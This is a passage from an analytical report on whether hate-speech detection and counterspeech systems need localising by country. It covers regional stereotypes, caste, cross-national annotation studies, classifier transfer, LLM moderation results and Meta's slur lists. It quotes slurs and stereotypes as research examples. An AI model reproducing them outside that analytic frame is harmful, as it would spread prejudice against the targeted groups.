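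The third source is the dispute over secularism, or laïcité. The 1905 law on the separation of church and state binds public institutions and guarantees individuals their freedom of worship. Laurent observes that people nevertheless cite it to demand that anyone wearing a visible religious sign, in practice mostly veiled women, stay out of public spaces. *Stereotypes and Intercultural Relations*, a journal editorial, summarises work that distinguishes an egalitarian "historic" laïcité from an assimilationist "new" one. Two French people can therefore invoke the same principle, one to defend a woman in a headscarf and the other to exclude her. A French reply can quote the 1905 law, but neither the complaint nor that reply would make much sense in England, which has an established church.

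Bila adds that France has long preferred assimilation and treats citizens as if their origins didn't matter. Politicians from minorities are reluctant to speak about anti-Muslim prejudice because voters may see it as favouring their own group. An appeal such as "as a Muslim, I find this hurtful" could meet more resistance in France than in a country where people routinely speak as members of a community. This follows from Bila's description of French politics, but nobody seems to have tested it.

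### Muslims in India

India provides a contrast from outside Europe. For *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement* (2023), Dev, Goyal and colleagues asked Indian students to write down stereotypes they knew. Muslim students wrote that people call Muslims "daring" and "terrorist", and Muslim women "oppressed".

Two of these three stereotypes would be familiar in Paris. The third, "daring", is close to a compliment and has no equivalent among the ten European narratives. So the stereotypes of Muslims in India and Europe overlap more than the histories do. But even where two countries share a stereotype, a reply may need different evidence against it. Most Indian Muslims belong to communities that have lived there for centuries, so praising the contribution of immigrant workers would be irrelevant. These are a few words from one survey of students,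 so they can't show which stereotypes of Muslims are most common in India.

### When the target group changes

Besides people from particular regions, the usual English list of target groups omits other groups that matter only locally. When Cuddy and colleagues asked students in Hong Kong to name the groups in their society, the answers included Mainlanders (people from mainland China) and Filipino maids. Classifying Filipino maids only as "women" and "migrants" would leave out their occupation, which is a large part of how people in Hong Kong think of them.

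The target can change even when the language stays the same. Since about 2015, several million Venezuelans have left their country, most for Colombia, Peru and other countries in the region. In Spain, much hostility to migrants is directed at Latin Americans and Africans, particularly Moroccans. An Ecuadorian therefore belongs to the majority in Quito, where many of the newcomers are Venezuelan, but to a target group in Madrid. The stereotypes are likely to differ too. Spaniards can complain that Moroccans don't speak Spanish, but this complaint hardly fits Ecuadorians in Spain or Venezuelans in Peru, who generally grew up speaking it. The stereotype content model suggests that people in Lima will see Venezuelans partly as competitors for work. Confirming these expectations would take surveys in each country.

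*SeeGULL Multilingual* (Bhutani, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) provides some direct evidence on Spanish. Three people in Spain and three in Mexico judged whether pairs of a group and a trait were stereotypes. All three Mexicans recognised "Guatemalan, indigenous" as a stereotype and none of the Spaniards did, probably because Guatemala borders Mexico. Two Spaniards and no Mexicans recognised "Filipinos, slaves", with the word for slaves in the feminine.

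But people also have stereotypes about groups they never meet. All three annotators in Bangladesh recognised "Venezuelan, corrupt", compared with one of three in India. Hardly any Venezuelans live in Bangladesh, so the stereotype must come from something other than contact or competition, possibly news about Venezuelan politics. Such a stereotype is easier to ignore in practice, since few people in Dhaka are likely to harass a Venezuelan.

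Many local stereotypes target people from a particular region of a country. Bhutani and colleagues' data include stereotypes of Corsicans as warlike in France, Lucanians (from southern Italy) as mafiosi, and southern Thais as terrorists in Thailand. The far south of Thailand has a Muslim majority and a long-running separatist insurgency. The stereotype of southern Thais may therefore be partly anti-Muslim, but a system that searches for words like "Muslim" or "Islam" would not find it.

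### Caste

Caste is a system of hereditary, ranked groups that has shaped marriage, work and status in India for centuries. Dalits are at the bottom, and others long treated them as "untouchable", believing that contact with them was polluting. Indian law now bans untouchability and sets quotas, called reservations, in public universities and government jobs for Scheduled Tribes and for Scheduled Castes, the official category that includes most Dalits.

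At least 121 of the stereotypes that Dev and colleagues collected concern caste. Students from Scheduled Castes reported that people call Dalits "uneducated" and "untouchable", and say that members of Scheduled Castes are poor and "get reservations" (quotas). Students from the general category, which has no such quotas, reported that Brahmins are stereotyped as superior and vegetarian, and Kshatriyas as warriors.

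The stereotype content model explains some of the stereotypes about Dalits. It links low status to a reputation for ignorance, and the complaint that Dalits "get reservations" (quotas) presents them as competitors for scarce university places. But the model describes stereotypes in terms of warmth and competence, which doesn't account for the belief that Dalits are impure. A Brahmin may refuse to share a cup with a Dalit engineer without doubting his skill, so a reply that only lists successful Dalits would not address that belief. Answering the complaint about reservations requires knowing how the quotas work and why they exist. American arguments about affirmative action are similar in some ways, but they concern race and involve different institutions and laws.

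Caste also doesn't fit under any category on the standard Western list. It differs from race because people of different castes may look alike, and from religion because most of the people who hold or face caste prejudice are Hindu. A classifier limited to these categories would probably label anti-Dalit messages as racism or miss them.

### Recording stereotypes by place

Since 2023, researchers have built several datasets that record where people recognise a stereotype, including SPICE (Dev and colleagues). SeeGULL Multilingual (Bhutani and colleagues) covers only national and regional groups, while *SHADES* (Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues, 2025) also includes gender, age, appearance and occupation. *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)* (Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues, 2025) reports what people in Latin America associate with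 different nationalities.

| Dataset | Who proposed the stereotypes | How the researchers checked them | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | students at public universities in India | they counted how many students gave each one | over 2,000 stereotypes from 655 surveys |
| SeeGULL Multilingual | Google's language model PaLM 2, from a few examples | three people in each country judged each one | 25,861 stereotypes, 20 languages, 23 countries |
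| SHADES | 43 native or fluent speakers | the speakers marked the regions where they recognised each one | 304 stereotypes, 16 languages, 37 regions |
| LACES | 83 people from 15 Latin American countries | other participants rated how well known each one was | 4,789 associations |

Each method misses some stereotypes. A language model can only generate what resembles its training text, so it tends to miss stereotypes that people rarely write down. Earlier Indian datasets, which used word lists or a language model, covered 27 groups. Dev and colleagues found about 500 more. But students in an open survey write what comes to mind first, so people in Delhi may know a stereotype that nobody there mentioned.

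To get past the obvious answers, Ivetta and colleagues showed each participant's contributions to the next, who could rate them and add new ones. The resulting collection includes more than prejudices. Its largest topic is food, with 792 associations, such as Chile with piscola, a drink, while negative traits account for only 338. Participants disagreed most about the negative traits, which were almost three times as common among the most disputed associations as among the rest. They were also more willing to confirm pleasant and neutral associations about their own country than about others. Because the answers depend on who is asked, it may be better not to rely on Argentines alone to learn what Argentines say about Bolivians.

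### How many stereotypes are specific to one country?

The clearest measurement comes from Portuguese, for which annotators in Portugal and Brazil judged the same 1,138 pairs of a group and an attribute from SeeGULL Multilingual. At least two of the three annotators in each country called the pair a stereotype for 45.4% of pairs in Portugal and 74.6% in Brazil. All three annotators in Portugal recognised "Crimeans, thieves" as a stereotype, but none in Brazil did. "Colombians, party-goers" had one vote in Portugal and three in Brazil.

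These totals imply that annotators in the two countries disagreed on at least 29% of the pairs. The true figure could be as high as 80%, because the totals don't show how many pairs were marked as stereotypes only in Portugal. Some of the gap may come from the choice of annotators. Each country had three, so one or two Brazilians who applied the label "stereotype" more readily could have raised the Brazilian figure considerably. Bhutani and colleagues also found differences between countries in Spanish and Bengali, which makes it less likely that the Portuguese result was an accident.

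They also compared their collection with an earlier English collection of nationality stereotypes. Only 949 of the 9,251 nationality stereotypes in the new dataset, about 10%, were also in the English one. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because it required an exact match after translation, so "stingy" and "miserly" would count as two stereotypes. Still, a system that used only the English list would have missed many of the stereotypes in the new dataset.

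Offensiveness appears to vary even more. Annotators rated about 22% of the Italian and Swahili stereotypes as at least somewhat offensive, compared with 2.7% of the Korean and 1.8% of the Hindi ones. But each language has its own list of stereotypes, so we can't tell from these percentages whether Kenyans take more offence than Indians at the same words or were given worse ones to rate. The Swahili list, for example, includes the claim that Somalis are rapists, which would offend people anywhere.

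Stereotypes may also differ between regions of the same country. In SPICE, 24 students in western India wrote that Gujaratis are businesspeople, but none in the north, south or east did. Gujarat is in the west, so proximity may explain this difference, as it does the difference between Mexican and Spanish stereotypes of Guatemalans.

Language models handle these differences badly. Spliethöver and colleagues tested whether four models could identify which statements from SHADES people in the United States, the Netherlands or China would recognise as stereotypes. The models classified far too many as recognised. With English prompts, they correctly rejected only 13% to 21% of the statements that Americans don't recognise as stereotypes. GPT-5.2, the largest of the four, did worst at 13%. Prompts in other languages sometimes helped, and the small European model Mistral rose from 21% in English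 to 42% in Chinese. The researchers had switched off GPT-5.2's reasoning, and newer models may do better. But a counterspeech system with this fault would treat prejudices as common in countries where few people know them, and its replies could introduce readers to new stereotypes.

### What crosses borders

Many stereotypes are common to much of the world. Mitchell and colleagues found that gender stereotypes were by far the most widely shared in SHADES. One stereotype about age, that children are pure at heart, came from a Hindi speaker, and annotators recognised it in more than 30 of the 37 regions. This count is slightly weaker evidence of worldwide spread than it seems, because 19 of the regions are Arabic-speaking, so a stereotype common in the Arab world could be recognised in more than half the regions without being recognised anywhere else. The only Spanish-speaking country on the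 list is the Dominican Republic, so Spain and Mexico are missing.

Some American stereotypes also apply in Latin America. *SESGO* (2025) is a set of 4,156 Spanish prompts for testing language models for bias. Most of the prompts were written for the region, but others were taken from an American test because their stereotypes were still relevant. Localising a resource this way takes little work, provided that someone who knows the region chooses the prompts, but it misses any local stereotypes that the American test doesn't cover.

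Willingness to look down on others may be more widespread than any particular stereotype. *Prejudice Against Immigrants Symptomizes a Larger Syndrome* analysed surveys from EU and English-speaking countries and concluded that ethnic and religious prejudice is probably a single attitude. People hostile to one ethnic or religious group tend to be hostile to others. The analysis left out attitudes to Jews, Hindus and Roma because surveys in too few of the countries asked about them.

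A local rebuttal may achieve little with the author of a hateful message if he dislikes outsiders in general. He may use whichever stereotype is common in his country, and could switch to another as soon as someone refuted it. But most people who read the exchange didn't write the message, and some of them have no general hostility to outsiders. They have heard for years that Dalits take places from better students, or that the law forbids headscarves in the street, and a correction might still change their minds.

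## Do people and classifiers from different countries agree on what is hateful?

People in different countries disagree about which posts are hateful, as we would expect, since they give some words different meanings and know different stereotypes. But people within one country also disagree, often nearly as much, so a difference between two countries means little until we know how much people within each country disagree.

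### Five English-speaking countries

The most useful test uses only English, so translation can't explain its results. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), Lee, Jung and colleagues built CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 online posts. They took 980 posts from an older, mostly American collection. To find the other 600, they asked people in Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa which groups are often insulted in their country and which words are used, then searched Reddit and the YouTube channels of local news broadcasters for those terms. Five people from each of these countries and five from the United States labelled every post as hate speech or not, and the majority vote within each country became that country's label.

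All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of the posts. One country disagreed with the other four on 25.5%, and the countries split three to two on the rest. Australia and Britain agreed most often, on 83.7% of posts, and Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74.0%. Agreement averaged 78.8% across the ten pairs of countries.

Missing local knowledge probably explains some of the splits. One post is a joke that people planted trees in Harlem to provide free public transit. It compares Black people to monkeys, but readers will miss this unless they know that Harlem is a historically Black part of New York. Four countries labelled the post as hate and South Africa didn't. Since 77% of the South African annotators were Black, they more likely missed the reference than found it harmless. Australia was the only country that didn't label a post containing a British slur for Travellers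 as hate. Agreement was also lower on the 600 local posts (76.2%) than on the mostly American ones (80.5%).

### How much of this is due to nationality?

Five people are a small sample, so another five from the same country might have voted differently. To measure this effect, Lee and colleagues randomly drew two groups of five from the 25 labels for each post, ignoring nationality. They took the majority vote in each group, counted how often the two groups agreed across the dataset, and repeated this 100,000 times. The random groups agreed on about 81% of posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

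So two countries disagreed on about 21% of posts on average, and two random groups on about 19%. The difference is too large to be an accident, at 2.6 standard deviations, but it is only two points. The figure of 56.2% therefore makes nationality look more important than it is. When countries split four to one, six of the ten possible pairs agree, and when they split three to two, four pairs do. This gives

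average pairwise agreement = (share unanimous) + 0.6 × (share split 4–1) + 0.4 × (share split 3–2),

which for CREHate is 0.562 + 0.6 × 0.255 + 0.4 × 0.183 = 0.788. If five random groups agreed pairwise on 81% of posts, and their splits had the same proportions, they would be unanimous on about 61%. Sorting people by country lowers unanimity from roughly 61% to 56%.

Agreement varied widely between pairs of countries. Australia and Britain agreed more often than random groups did, while Singapore and South Africa fell seven points short of them. But some of these differences may come from who signed up in each country, not only from nationality. The researchers recruited Australians, Britons and South Africans through one website, Americans through a second and Singaporeans through a third. About 73% of the South African annotators were in their twenties, compared with 3% of the Americans.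 Labels in the dataset also differed significantly by race, gender and education.

Lee and colleagues also compared each pair of countries' agreement with an index of how much their cultural norms differ. Pairs with more distant norms agreed less (correlation −0.66). But the four pairs with large distances all include Singapore, and the other six are close together near the bottom of the scale, so the correlation adds little to the finding that Singapore was unusual. Of the other four countries, South Africa is the closest to Singapore on this index, yet Singapore agreed with it least.

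The instructions may also have made opinion within each country look more uniform than it is. Annotators had to consider how people of their nationality would see each post, so some may have withheld personal opinions they thought were rare in their country.

### Sarcasm and divisive topics

Slurs and stereotypes explain only part of the disagreement. Two of the researchers looked for the likely reasons in a sample of 400 of the 692 posts that the countries labelled differently. They attributed 44.3% of the disagreement to ambiguity and 37.5% to subjectivity. Sarcasm was the most common specific reason, followed by annotators' personal bias on divisive topics and then swearing. In one of their examples of sarcasm, a commenter asks whether gay people have cards and whether the cards are sparkly, which could be contemptuous or just silly. In an example of personal bias, a post accuses an Irish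 person of supporting the IRA's "murderers", and readers will judge it partly by their view of the IRA.

This result complicates the argument for localisation, because people in the same country also disagree about sarcasm and politics, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. The two researchers inferred the reasons for disagreement themselves instead of asking the annotators, and their first judgements agreed only moderately (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They also used another team's list of general reasons for disagreement. The list has no entry for an unfamiliar slur or stereotype, so the analysis could not have found that these were the main cause.

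Sarcasm can also depend on local knowledge. A Singaporean comment asks whether husbands go to church for gay sex now that 377A is gone. Readers can't tell what the commenter is mocking unless they know that Section 377A was Singapore's law against sex between men. The researchers classified this post as lacking information, but it is also sarcastic. The Harlem joke likewise depends on both wit and geography.

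### Translated memes

In *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) extended the comparison to other languages. They collected 300 memes (captioned pictures) from an English-language website and had the captions translated into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, with native speakers checking each translation. At least five people from each of the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China then labelled each meme in their own language.

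All five countries agreed on only 44% of the memes. On average, two countries agreed on 74%, compared with 79% for random groups. The United States and Germany agreed most often, at 78%, and the United States and India least often, at 67%. These gaps are larger than most in CREHate, as expected for countries that share neither a language nor a colonial history. But most of the disagreement would also have occurred between random groups.

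Some of the remaining disagreement comes from different thresholds for calling a meme hateful. Chinese annotators labelled 63% of the memes as hateful and Americans 51%. Even if both groups had ranked the memes identically by hatefulness, they would have disagreed on 12% of them. A system could correct for this by flagging more or fewer messages in each country, without using any information about local slurs or history.

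Other disagreements can't be fixed this way. Only Germans found the caption "just in time for new year in cologne" hateful. New Year's Eve 2015 in Cologne led to about 1,200 criminal complaints, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and a bitter argument over refugees. A reader who doesn't know this could think the caption is about fireworks.

To find out why Americans and Indians disagreed, Bui and colleagues asked seven people who spoke Hindi and English and had ties to both countries. About 54% of their explanations concerned social norms or sensitivity about minorities. Another 31% concerned history, politics or a stereotype that doesn't exist in one of the countries. Translation errors accounted for 5%, and the remaining 10% were ambiguous cases. These explanations are more informative than those for CREHate because they come from people who know both places. But the researchers had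 removed captions with wordplay and chosen political and social topics, so the percentages don't describe memes in general.

Agreement varied by topic. Annotators from different countries agreed on average on 78% of memes about religion but only 61% of those about transgender people. American and Chinese annotators agreed on just 42% of the memes about transgender people. The memes covered 15 topics, and these figures rest on a small number of memes.

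### Twenty-one countries

*D3CODE*, by Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), is the largest of these studies. The researchers asked 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, to rate 4,554 English comments on a scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from each region rated each comment. Offensiveness is broader than hate speech because it includes insults unrelated to a person's group. The researchers deliberately included many comments on which earlier raters had disagreed, so the results exaggerate how much people disagree about ordinary comments.

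Regions disagreed most about comments that mention a religion, gender or sexual orientation, which are the ones a counterspeech system would have to deal with. Majorities in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania found one complaint about transgender athletes offensive, but majorities in India and its neighbours, East Asia, sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe did not. The regions therefore don't divide neatly into the West and the rest. However, some regions had as few as three raters, so one person could have changed a region's verdict.

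Raters could also answer that they didn't understand a comment. People in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did this for about 6% of the comments, compared with 2% to 4% elsewhere. Raters elsewhere were probably less willing to admit confusion and guessed instead, since Americans are unlikely to understand English comments less well than Brazilians do. If so, some of the apparent cultural differences in English-language studies come from readers who misunderstood the comments.

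### Moving a classifier to another country

A classifier trained in one country may repeat that country's judgements when used elsewhere. To measure this, Castillo-López and colleagues trained BETO, a Spanish language model, on tweets from one of two regions and tested it on tweets from both.

They report the results as macro-F1, a score that prevents a classifier from doing well by ignoring the rarer class. For hateful tweets, precision is the share of flagged tweets that really are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful tweets that the classifier flags. The two combine into

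F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the hateful tweets and the harmless ones. In the researchers' immigration data, 13.9% of the tweets are xenophobic. A classifier that called every tweet harmless would therefore be right 86% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only about 46 out of 100.

| Training tweets | Misogyny, tested on Spain | Misogyny, tested on Latin America | Xenophobia, tested on Spain | Xenophobia, tested on Latin America |
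|---|---|---|---|---|
| from Spain | 89.6 | 70.5 | 69.6 | 64.9 |
| from Latin America | 71.4 | 81.8 | 62.8 | 73.3 |

The misogyny detector trained on tweets from Spain scored 89.6 there but 70.5 on Latin American tweets. Some of this drop may arise because the Latin American tweets are harder to classify, as even the detector trained on them scored only 81.8. Comparing both detectors on the same tweets is fairer. The detector trained on the other region's tweets scored 18 points lower than the local one in Spain and 11 points lower in Latin America. For xenophobia, the gaps were 7 points in Spain and 8 in Latin America.

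Out of 746 tweets from Spain, the misogyny detector trained on tweets from that country got 75 wrong, and the one trained on Latin American tweets got 239 wrong. The Latin American detector missed 131 misogynistic tweets and flagged 108 harmless ones. A counterspeech system that used it would leave many insults unanswered and rebuke people who had insulted nobody.

### Are the Spanish results really about countries?

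The misogyny experiment can't separate the effect of differences between varieties of Spanish from the effect of how each dataset was made. All the tweets from Spain came from one dataset. More than half of the available Latin American tweets came from another, for which a different team searched for sexist keywords in Mexico and one person labelled the results. Classifiers usually do worse on a new dataset even when it comes from the same country, because each team searches for different words and uses different standards to label what it finds.

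The immigration data provide a cleaner test because the same team collected all these tweets in the same weeks and labelled them with the same guidelines. The loss was smaller than for misogyny, which suggests that differences between the collections caused some of the misogyny loss. It could also mean that misogynistic insults vary more between regions than xenophobic ones do.

However, the immigration tweets from Spain are about migrants from Latin America and Africa, while those from Latin America are about Venezuelans. The researchers searched for 72 terms specific to Spain, 18 specific to Latin America and 26 general ones, most of them names and nicknames for nationalities. A detector trained only on hostility to Moroccans may not recognise a nickname for Venezuelans. That is a reason to localise, but it doesn't show that the words mean different things in Quito and Madrid. The same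 problem could arise between two Spanish cities with different migrants.

The samples were also small. Each xenophobia detector was trained on 840 tweets and tested on 450, of which perhaps 60 were hateful. When the detector trained on Latin American tweets was tested on tweets from Spain, its scores over five training runs had a standard deviation of 5.6 points, nearly as large as the drop in performance they are meant to demonstrate.

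All three annotators of the immigration tweets came from Latin America, though the one who settled disputes had lived in Spain for a long time. They may have missed some hostility that a Spaniard would notice. If they applied Latin American standards to both halves, the halves would look more alike than they are, and the true loss could be larger than measured.

A test outside hate speech suggests that regional Spanish by itself is not a great obstacle for language models. In *Lost in Variation?*, Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri (2025) asked people from Cuba, Ecuador, Uruguay, Andalusia and Tenerife to rewrite standard Spanish sentences the way people speak where they come from. They then tested whether models could still tell if one sentence followed from another or contradicted it. The accuracy of models trained for this task fell by only about 1 to 2.5 points. But many of the rewritten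 sentences differed mainly in spelling, to show a local accent, and some contributors struggled to find anything to change. Insults probably differ more between regions than everyday sentences do, so this small drop doesn't cast doubt on the loss in detecting misogyny, though it limits how much of that loss we can attribute to grammar and accent.

### Swear words that aren't hateful

A classifier can mistake an ordinary swear word for hate speech if it hasn't been trained on the language. In *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection* (2021), Nozza trained multilingual models to detect hate speech against women and immigrants in some languages and tested them on another, using English, Spanish and Italian. In one harmless Italian message, the writer asks how on earth anyone can break the washing machine, and ends with "porca puttana". This literally means roughly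 "slut bitch", but Italians use it the way English speakers use "bloody hell". A model trained on Italian classified the message correctly, while one trained on English and Spanish labelled it hateful.

This failure resembles the one with the "fregar" remark about washing up, except that here a literal translation makes things worse. Such interjections are common in harmless posts, so a model that takes them literally will often be wrong. Nozza concluded that hate speech detection doesn't transfer reliably to a new language without examples from that language. Adding a few such examples improved the results by 16%, which suggests that the problem is fairly easy to reduce.

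The study compares languages, so it can't show how large the same effect is between countries that share a language. But swear words also vary within a language, and Lee and colleagues listed swearing among the main reasons for disagreements in English.

### Newer models

The Spanish and Italian experiments used small models with little knowledge beyond their training examples. Large language models are trained on text from almost everywhere, so they might need less local training. In early studies, their labels matched those of Americans most closely. In CREHate, GPT-4 matched 80.6% of the American labels but 74.7% of the Singaporean ones. Singaporeans agreed less among themselves, but that does not fully explain the gap. On posts where all five annotators from a country agreed, GPT-4 still matched 95% of the American labels and 87% of the Singaporean ones. In the study of memes, Bui and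 colleagues tested five models with different languages and inputs. The models' labels were closest to the American ones in 42 of the 50 combinations.

Telling a model which country it is judging for didn't improve its agreement with people from that country in either study. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a post was hateful "in Singapore", its agreement with Singaporeans fell slightly, to 73.3%. When Bui and colleagues named the country in the prompt, GPT-4o matched that country's labels 1.2 to 2.8 points less often, depending on the country, though none of these drops was statistically significant. Writing the prompt in the local language didn't significantly change GPT-4o's agreement with that country either.

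The more recent *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested models on existing collections of memes in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Mexican Spanish, and found that native-language prompts did not always help. The prompt's language made little difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model overall. Native-language prompts helped one small model greatly but made GPT-4o-mini worse on average when it had no examples to follow, because it began to flag harmless memes that contained slang or aggressive words. Translating the captions before classification, a common shortcut, lowered performance, while giving the models one example for each label, chosen by native speakers, improved it.

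Explaining the local background may be more effective than naming the place. *LLM-C3MOD* (2025) describes a trial with 12 Korean comments that depend on knowledge of Korean society or internet culture. Three people from outside Korea classified them with an average score of 0.22, well below chance. With notes explaining the Korean background, they reached 0.61. GPT-4o rose from 0.67 to 0.92 with the same notes. The large improvement is encouraging, but the trial was small and the researchers picked the comments by hand, so it can't show how often notes would help with ordinary traffic. The person or program writing the notes must also recognise that a comment contains a local reference.

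Local slang was less of an obstacle in Argentina than one might expect. *Exploring Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection in Rioplatense Spanish* (Pérez, Miguel and Cotik, 2025) compares three language models with a version of BETO trained on about 36,000 labelled Argentine comments. The test used replies to Argentine news outlets on Twitter. Rioplatense, the Spanish of Argentina and Uruguay, has many words of its own. "Trola", for instance, means a lie in Spain but is an insult for a woman in Argentina. For the three language models, the prompts identified the tweets as Argentine and included 12 examples. BETO had an average F1 of 63.5 across the four kinds of hate speech tested, GPT-3.5 had 47.8, and the other two scored lower.

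The language models' main fault was flagging too many comments as hateful, but all the detectors that the researchers compared on this point did better on comments with regional words than on those without. GPT-3.5, for example, scored 50 with regional words and 37 without. This is probably because many of the regional words are insults, such as "planero", a contemptuous word for someone who lives on state benefits, so a model that recognises them can detect hate more easily.

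Comments with no slur were often harder to classify, for instance when readers mocked a transgender footballer. One told her to "ponga huevos", roughly "show some balls", which is ordinary encouragement in football but a jibe at a trans woman. GPT-3.5 recognised that insult but missed another comment, which said that she would bring the team goals and plenty of "huevos". A list of Argentine slurs would have helped with the easier cases but not with this one. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and newer models may recognise both insults.

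The latest large audit shows that even a much newer model has trouble with everyday posts. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022, covering eight languages and four mainly English-speaking countries. GPT-5.1 found most of the hateful tweets but also flagged a great many harmless ones. Detection in general was particularly poor for non-European languages. It was also worse for English than for several other European languages, even though developers have far more English data, so more data alone is not enough.

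The rarity of hate speech explains much of this. Only about 0.29% of tweets were hateful, whereas researchers often build test sets that are nearly half hateful. Out of 100,000 tweets, a detector that catches 90% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag about 261 hateful tweets and 1,994 harmless ones. If a program replied to every flagged tweet, almost nine out of ten replies would go to people who hadn't written any hate speech. This would happen even if countries didn't differ, and their differences make it worse.

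Tonneau and colleagues found that the better detectors still ranked tweets well. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that the detectors scored as most likely to be hateful. This is enough for a system in which people who know the country review the highest-scoring tweets before anyone replies.

### Is nationality the right unit?

People within the same country also disagree about what is hateful. In the five countries in CREHate, agreement between individual annotators ranged from 0.34 in Singapore to 0.46 in the United States, where 1 is perfect agreement. Trained annotators also disagree. Tonneau and colleagues counted 423 tweets that at least one of three trained annotators had called hateful, but all three had called only 103 of them hateful.

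Regions are no more uniform than countries. In D3CODE, agreement between people from the same region ranged from 0.09 to 0.14, while agreement with people from other regions ranged from 0.09 to 0.11. Knowing that two people both live in Latin America therefore does little to predict whether they will agree on a comment. Davani and colleagues also grouped participants by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values such as loyalty, purity and care. Of the six groups, one had higher internal agreement than any region (0.18), but another had lower agreement than any region (0.07).

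Cai and Zafarani (2025), in *Seeing Hate Differently*, reached a similar result when they reanalysed CREHate by comparing individuals instead of national majorities. Two Singaporeans agreed less often than a Singaporean and an American did. A national majority vote hides this because it reduces five people's differing labels to one.

Cai and Zafarani then tried to predict how each annotator would label a post. Giving the language model Llama 2 an annotator's background, such as country, religion and gender, didn't improve its accuracy, which went from 57.2% to 56.8%. Showing it how the annotator had labelled earlier posts raised its accuracy to 61.5%. GPT-5 reached 71%, still below the 76% of small models trained on the data. Cai and Zafarani's own method, which combines several background traits, reached 77.4% with its profile of the annotator and 76.2% without it, so knowing a person's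 background added about one point to the accuracy possible from the post alone.

A country's labels can also leave out the views of the people a post attacks. One Singaporean comment in CREHate calls the "holier than thou" attitude of Malays sickening. Australians and Britons labelled it as hate, and Singaporeans did not. Singaporeans may know from experience that the remark is mild, but the five people who decided their label may well have included no Malays. Nearly all Malay Singaporeans are Muslim, and only about 5% of the Singaporean annotators were. Recruiting Malay Singaporeans might solve this problem, but recruiting more Singaporeans in the same way would not.

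The best way to group annotators depends on why they disagree. When outsiders don't know what a reference means, as with Harlem, 377A or New Year's Eve in Cologne, labels from local people should count for more, because averaging them with labels from uninformed readers makes the data worse. The group that understands the reference may be smaller than a nation, such as the residents of one city or the users of one forum, or it may be larger, since many people outside the United States know what Harlem is.

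Local knowledge can't settle disagreements between people who understand a post equally well, as may be the case with memes about transgender people. Most Chinese annotators might tolerate a meme that most Americans find hateful, or the reverse, but a platform couldn't decide from either result whether it ought to reply. Davani and colleagues warn that moderation rules need not differ between groups just because the groups take offence at different things. A charity that defends transgender people would presumably want to reply to a hateful meme in both countries, and could use the national differences to estimate how many readers are likely to agree with it.

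## What happened when platforms kept country lists of slurs?

A system has to find hate speech before it can reply to it. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has made the largest documented attempt to detect hate speech locally, by keeping separate lists of banned slurs for different parts of the world. Meta uses the lists to remove posts rather than reply to them, but recognising a local slur is the same task in both cases.

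In *Hard Questions*, Allan (2017), then a policy executive at Facebook, uses the slogan "burn flags not fags" to illustrate the difficulty. He points out that it could be an attack on gay people, an attempt to reclaim the slur, or a call to burn flags in protest. A British writer could also mean it as advice to stop smoking, because "fag" is a common British word for a cigarette.

### How the lists work

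Each list covers a market, which Meta defines as a combination of countries and languages or dialects. A market often spans several countries. One includes Spanish posts from Chile, Uruguay, Argentina and Paraguay, so a word that is an insult only in Argentina has to be listed for all four countries or for none.

Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists*, last updated in 2022, describes how a word gets onto a list. A regional team studies how people use the word, gathers news reports and academic articles, and collects at least 50 posts that contain it. Policy staff then decide whether it fits Meta's definition of a slur. The lists come with guidance on permitted uses, such as applying the word to oneself, reporting or condemning someone else's use of it, or using it with a different meaning.

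A random sample of 50 posts containing a word will usually include a common innocent meaning but may miss a rare one. If 2% of all posts containing the word use it harmlessly, the chance that the sample includes none of them is 0.98^50, or about 36%. On a platform of Facebook's size, that 2% can be thousands of posts.

Software assigns posts that need review to reviewers by language and country, usually giving more weight to language, so a post in French from Argentina goes to the reviewers for French markets. If a post contains a slur in a different language from the rest, the software highlights the word for reviewers in every market. Reviewers who can't tell how the writer meant a word tend to remove the post.

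Meta audits the lists once a year. Meta's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024, updated 2025) also reports extra audits around elections and during crises.

It is much less clear where a ban applies. Meta created the Oversight Board to review its decisions on individual posts. In *South Africa slurs*, a 2021 decision, the Board asked the company, then called Facebook, whether a slur on one market's list was banned everywhere. Facebook answered that the prohibition was global but the choice of words was specific to each market. When the Board asked again, Facebook said that the policy banned a listed word "in that market".

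This could mean posts written there, posts about the place, or posts that people there read. A South African living in London who writes to friends in Durban might be covered under any of these readings or none. A year later, in *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022), the Oversight Board still found the matter confusing and asked Meta to publish an explanation. Meta's page on the lists explains how software chooses the reviewer, but not whether the South African in London would be covered.

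The lists are secret. In 2021, a minority of the Board wanted Facebook to publish them. The majority first wanted to know more about the risks, including the risk that people would use a published list to find ways around it.

### "Kalar" in Myanmar

The best-known failure happened in May 2017, five years before Meta explained its lists in public, when Facebook began to remove posts that contained the word "kalar". This is a traditional Burmese word for people of Indian origin and for Indian things, but Buddhist nationalists have turned it into a slur against Muslims, especially the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in western Myanmar.

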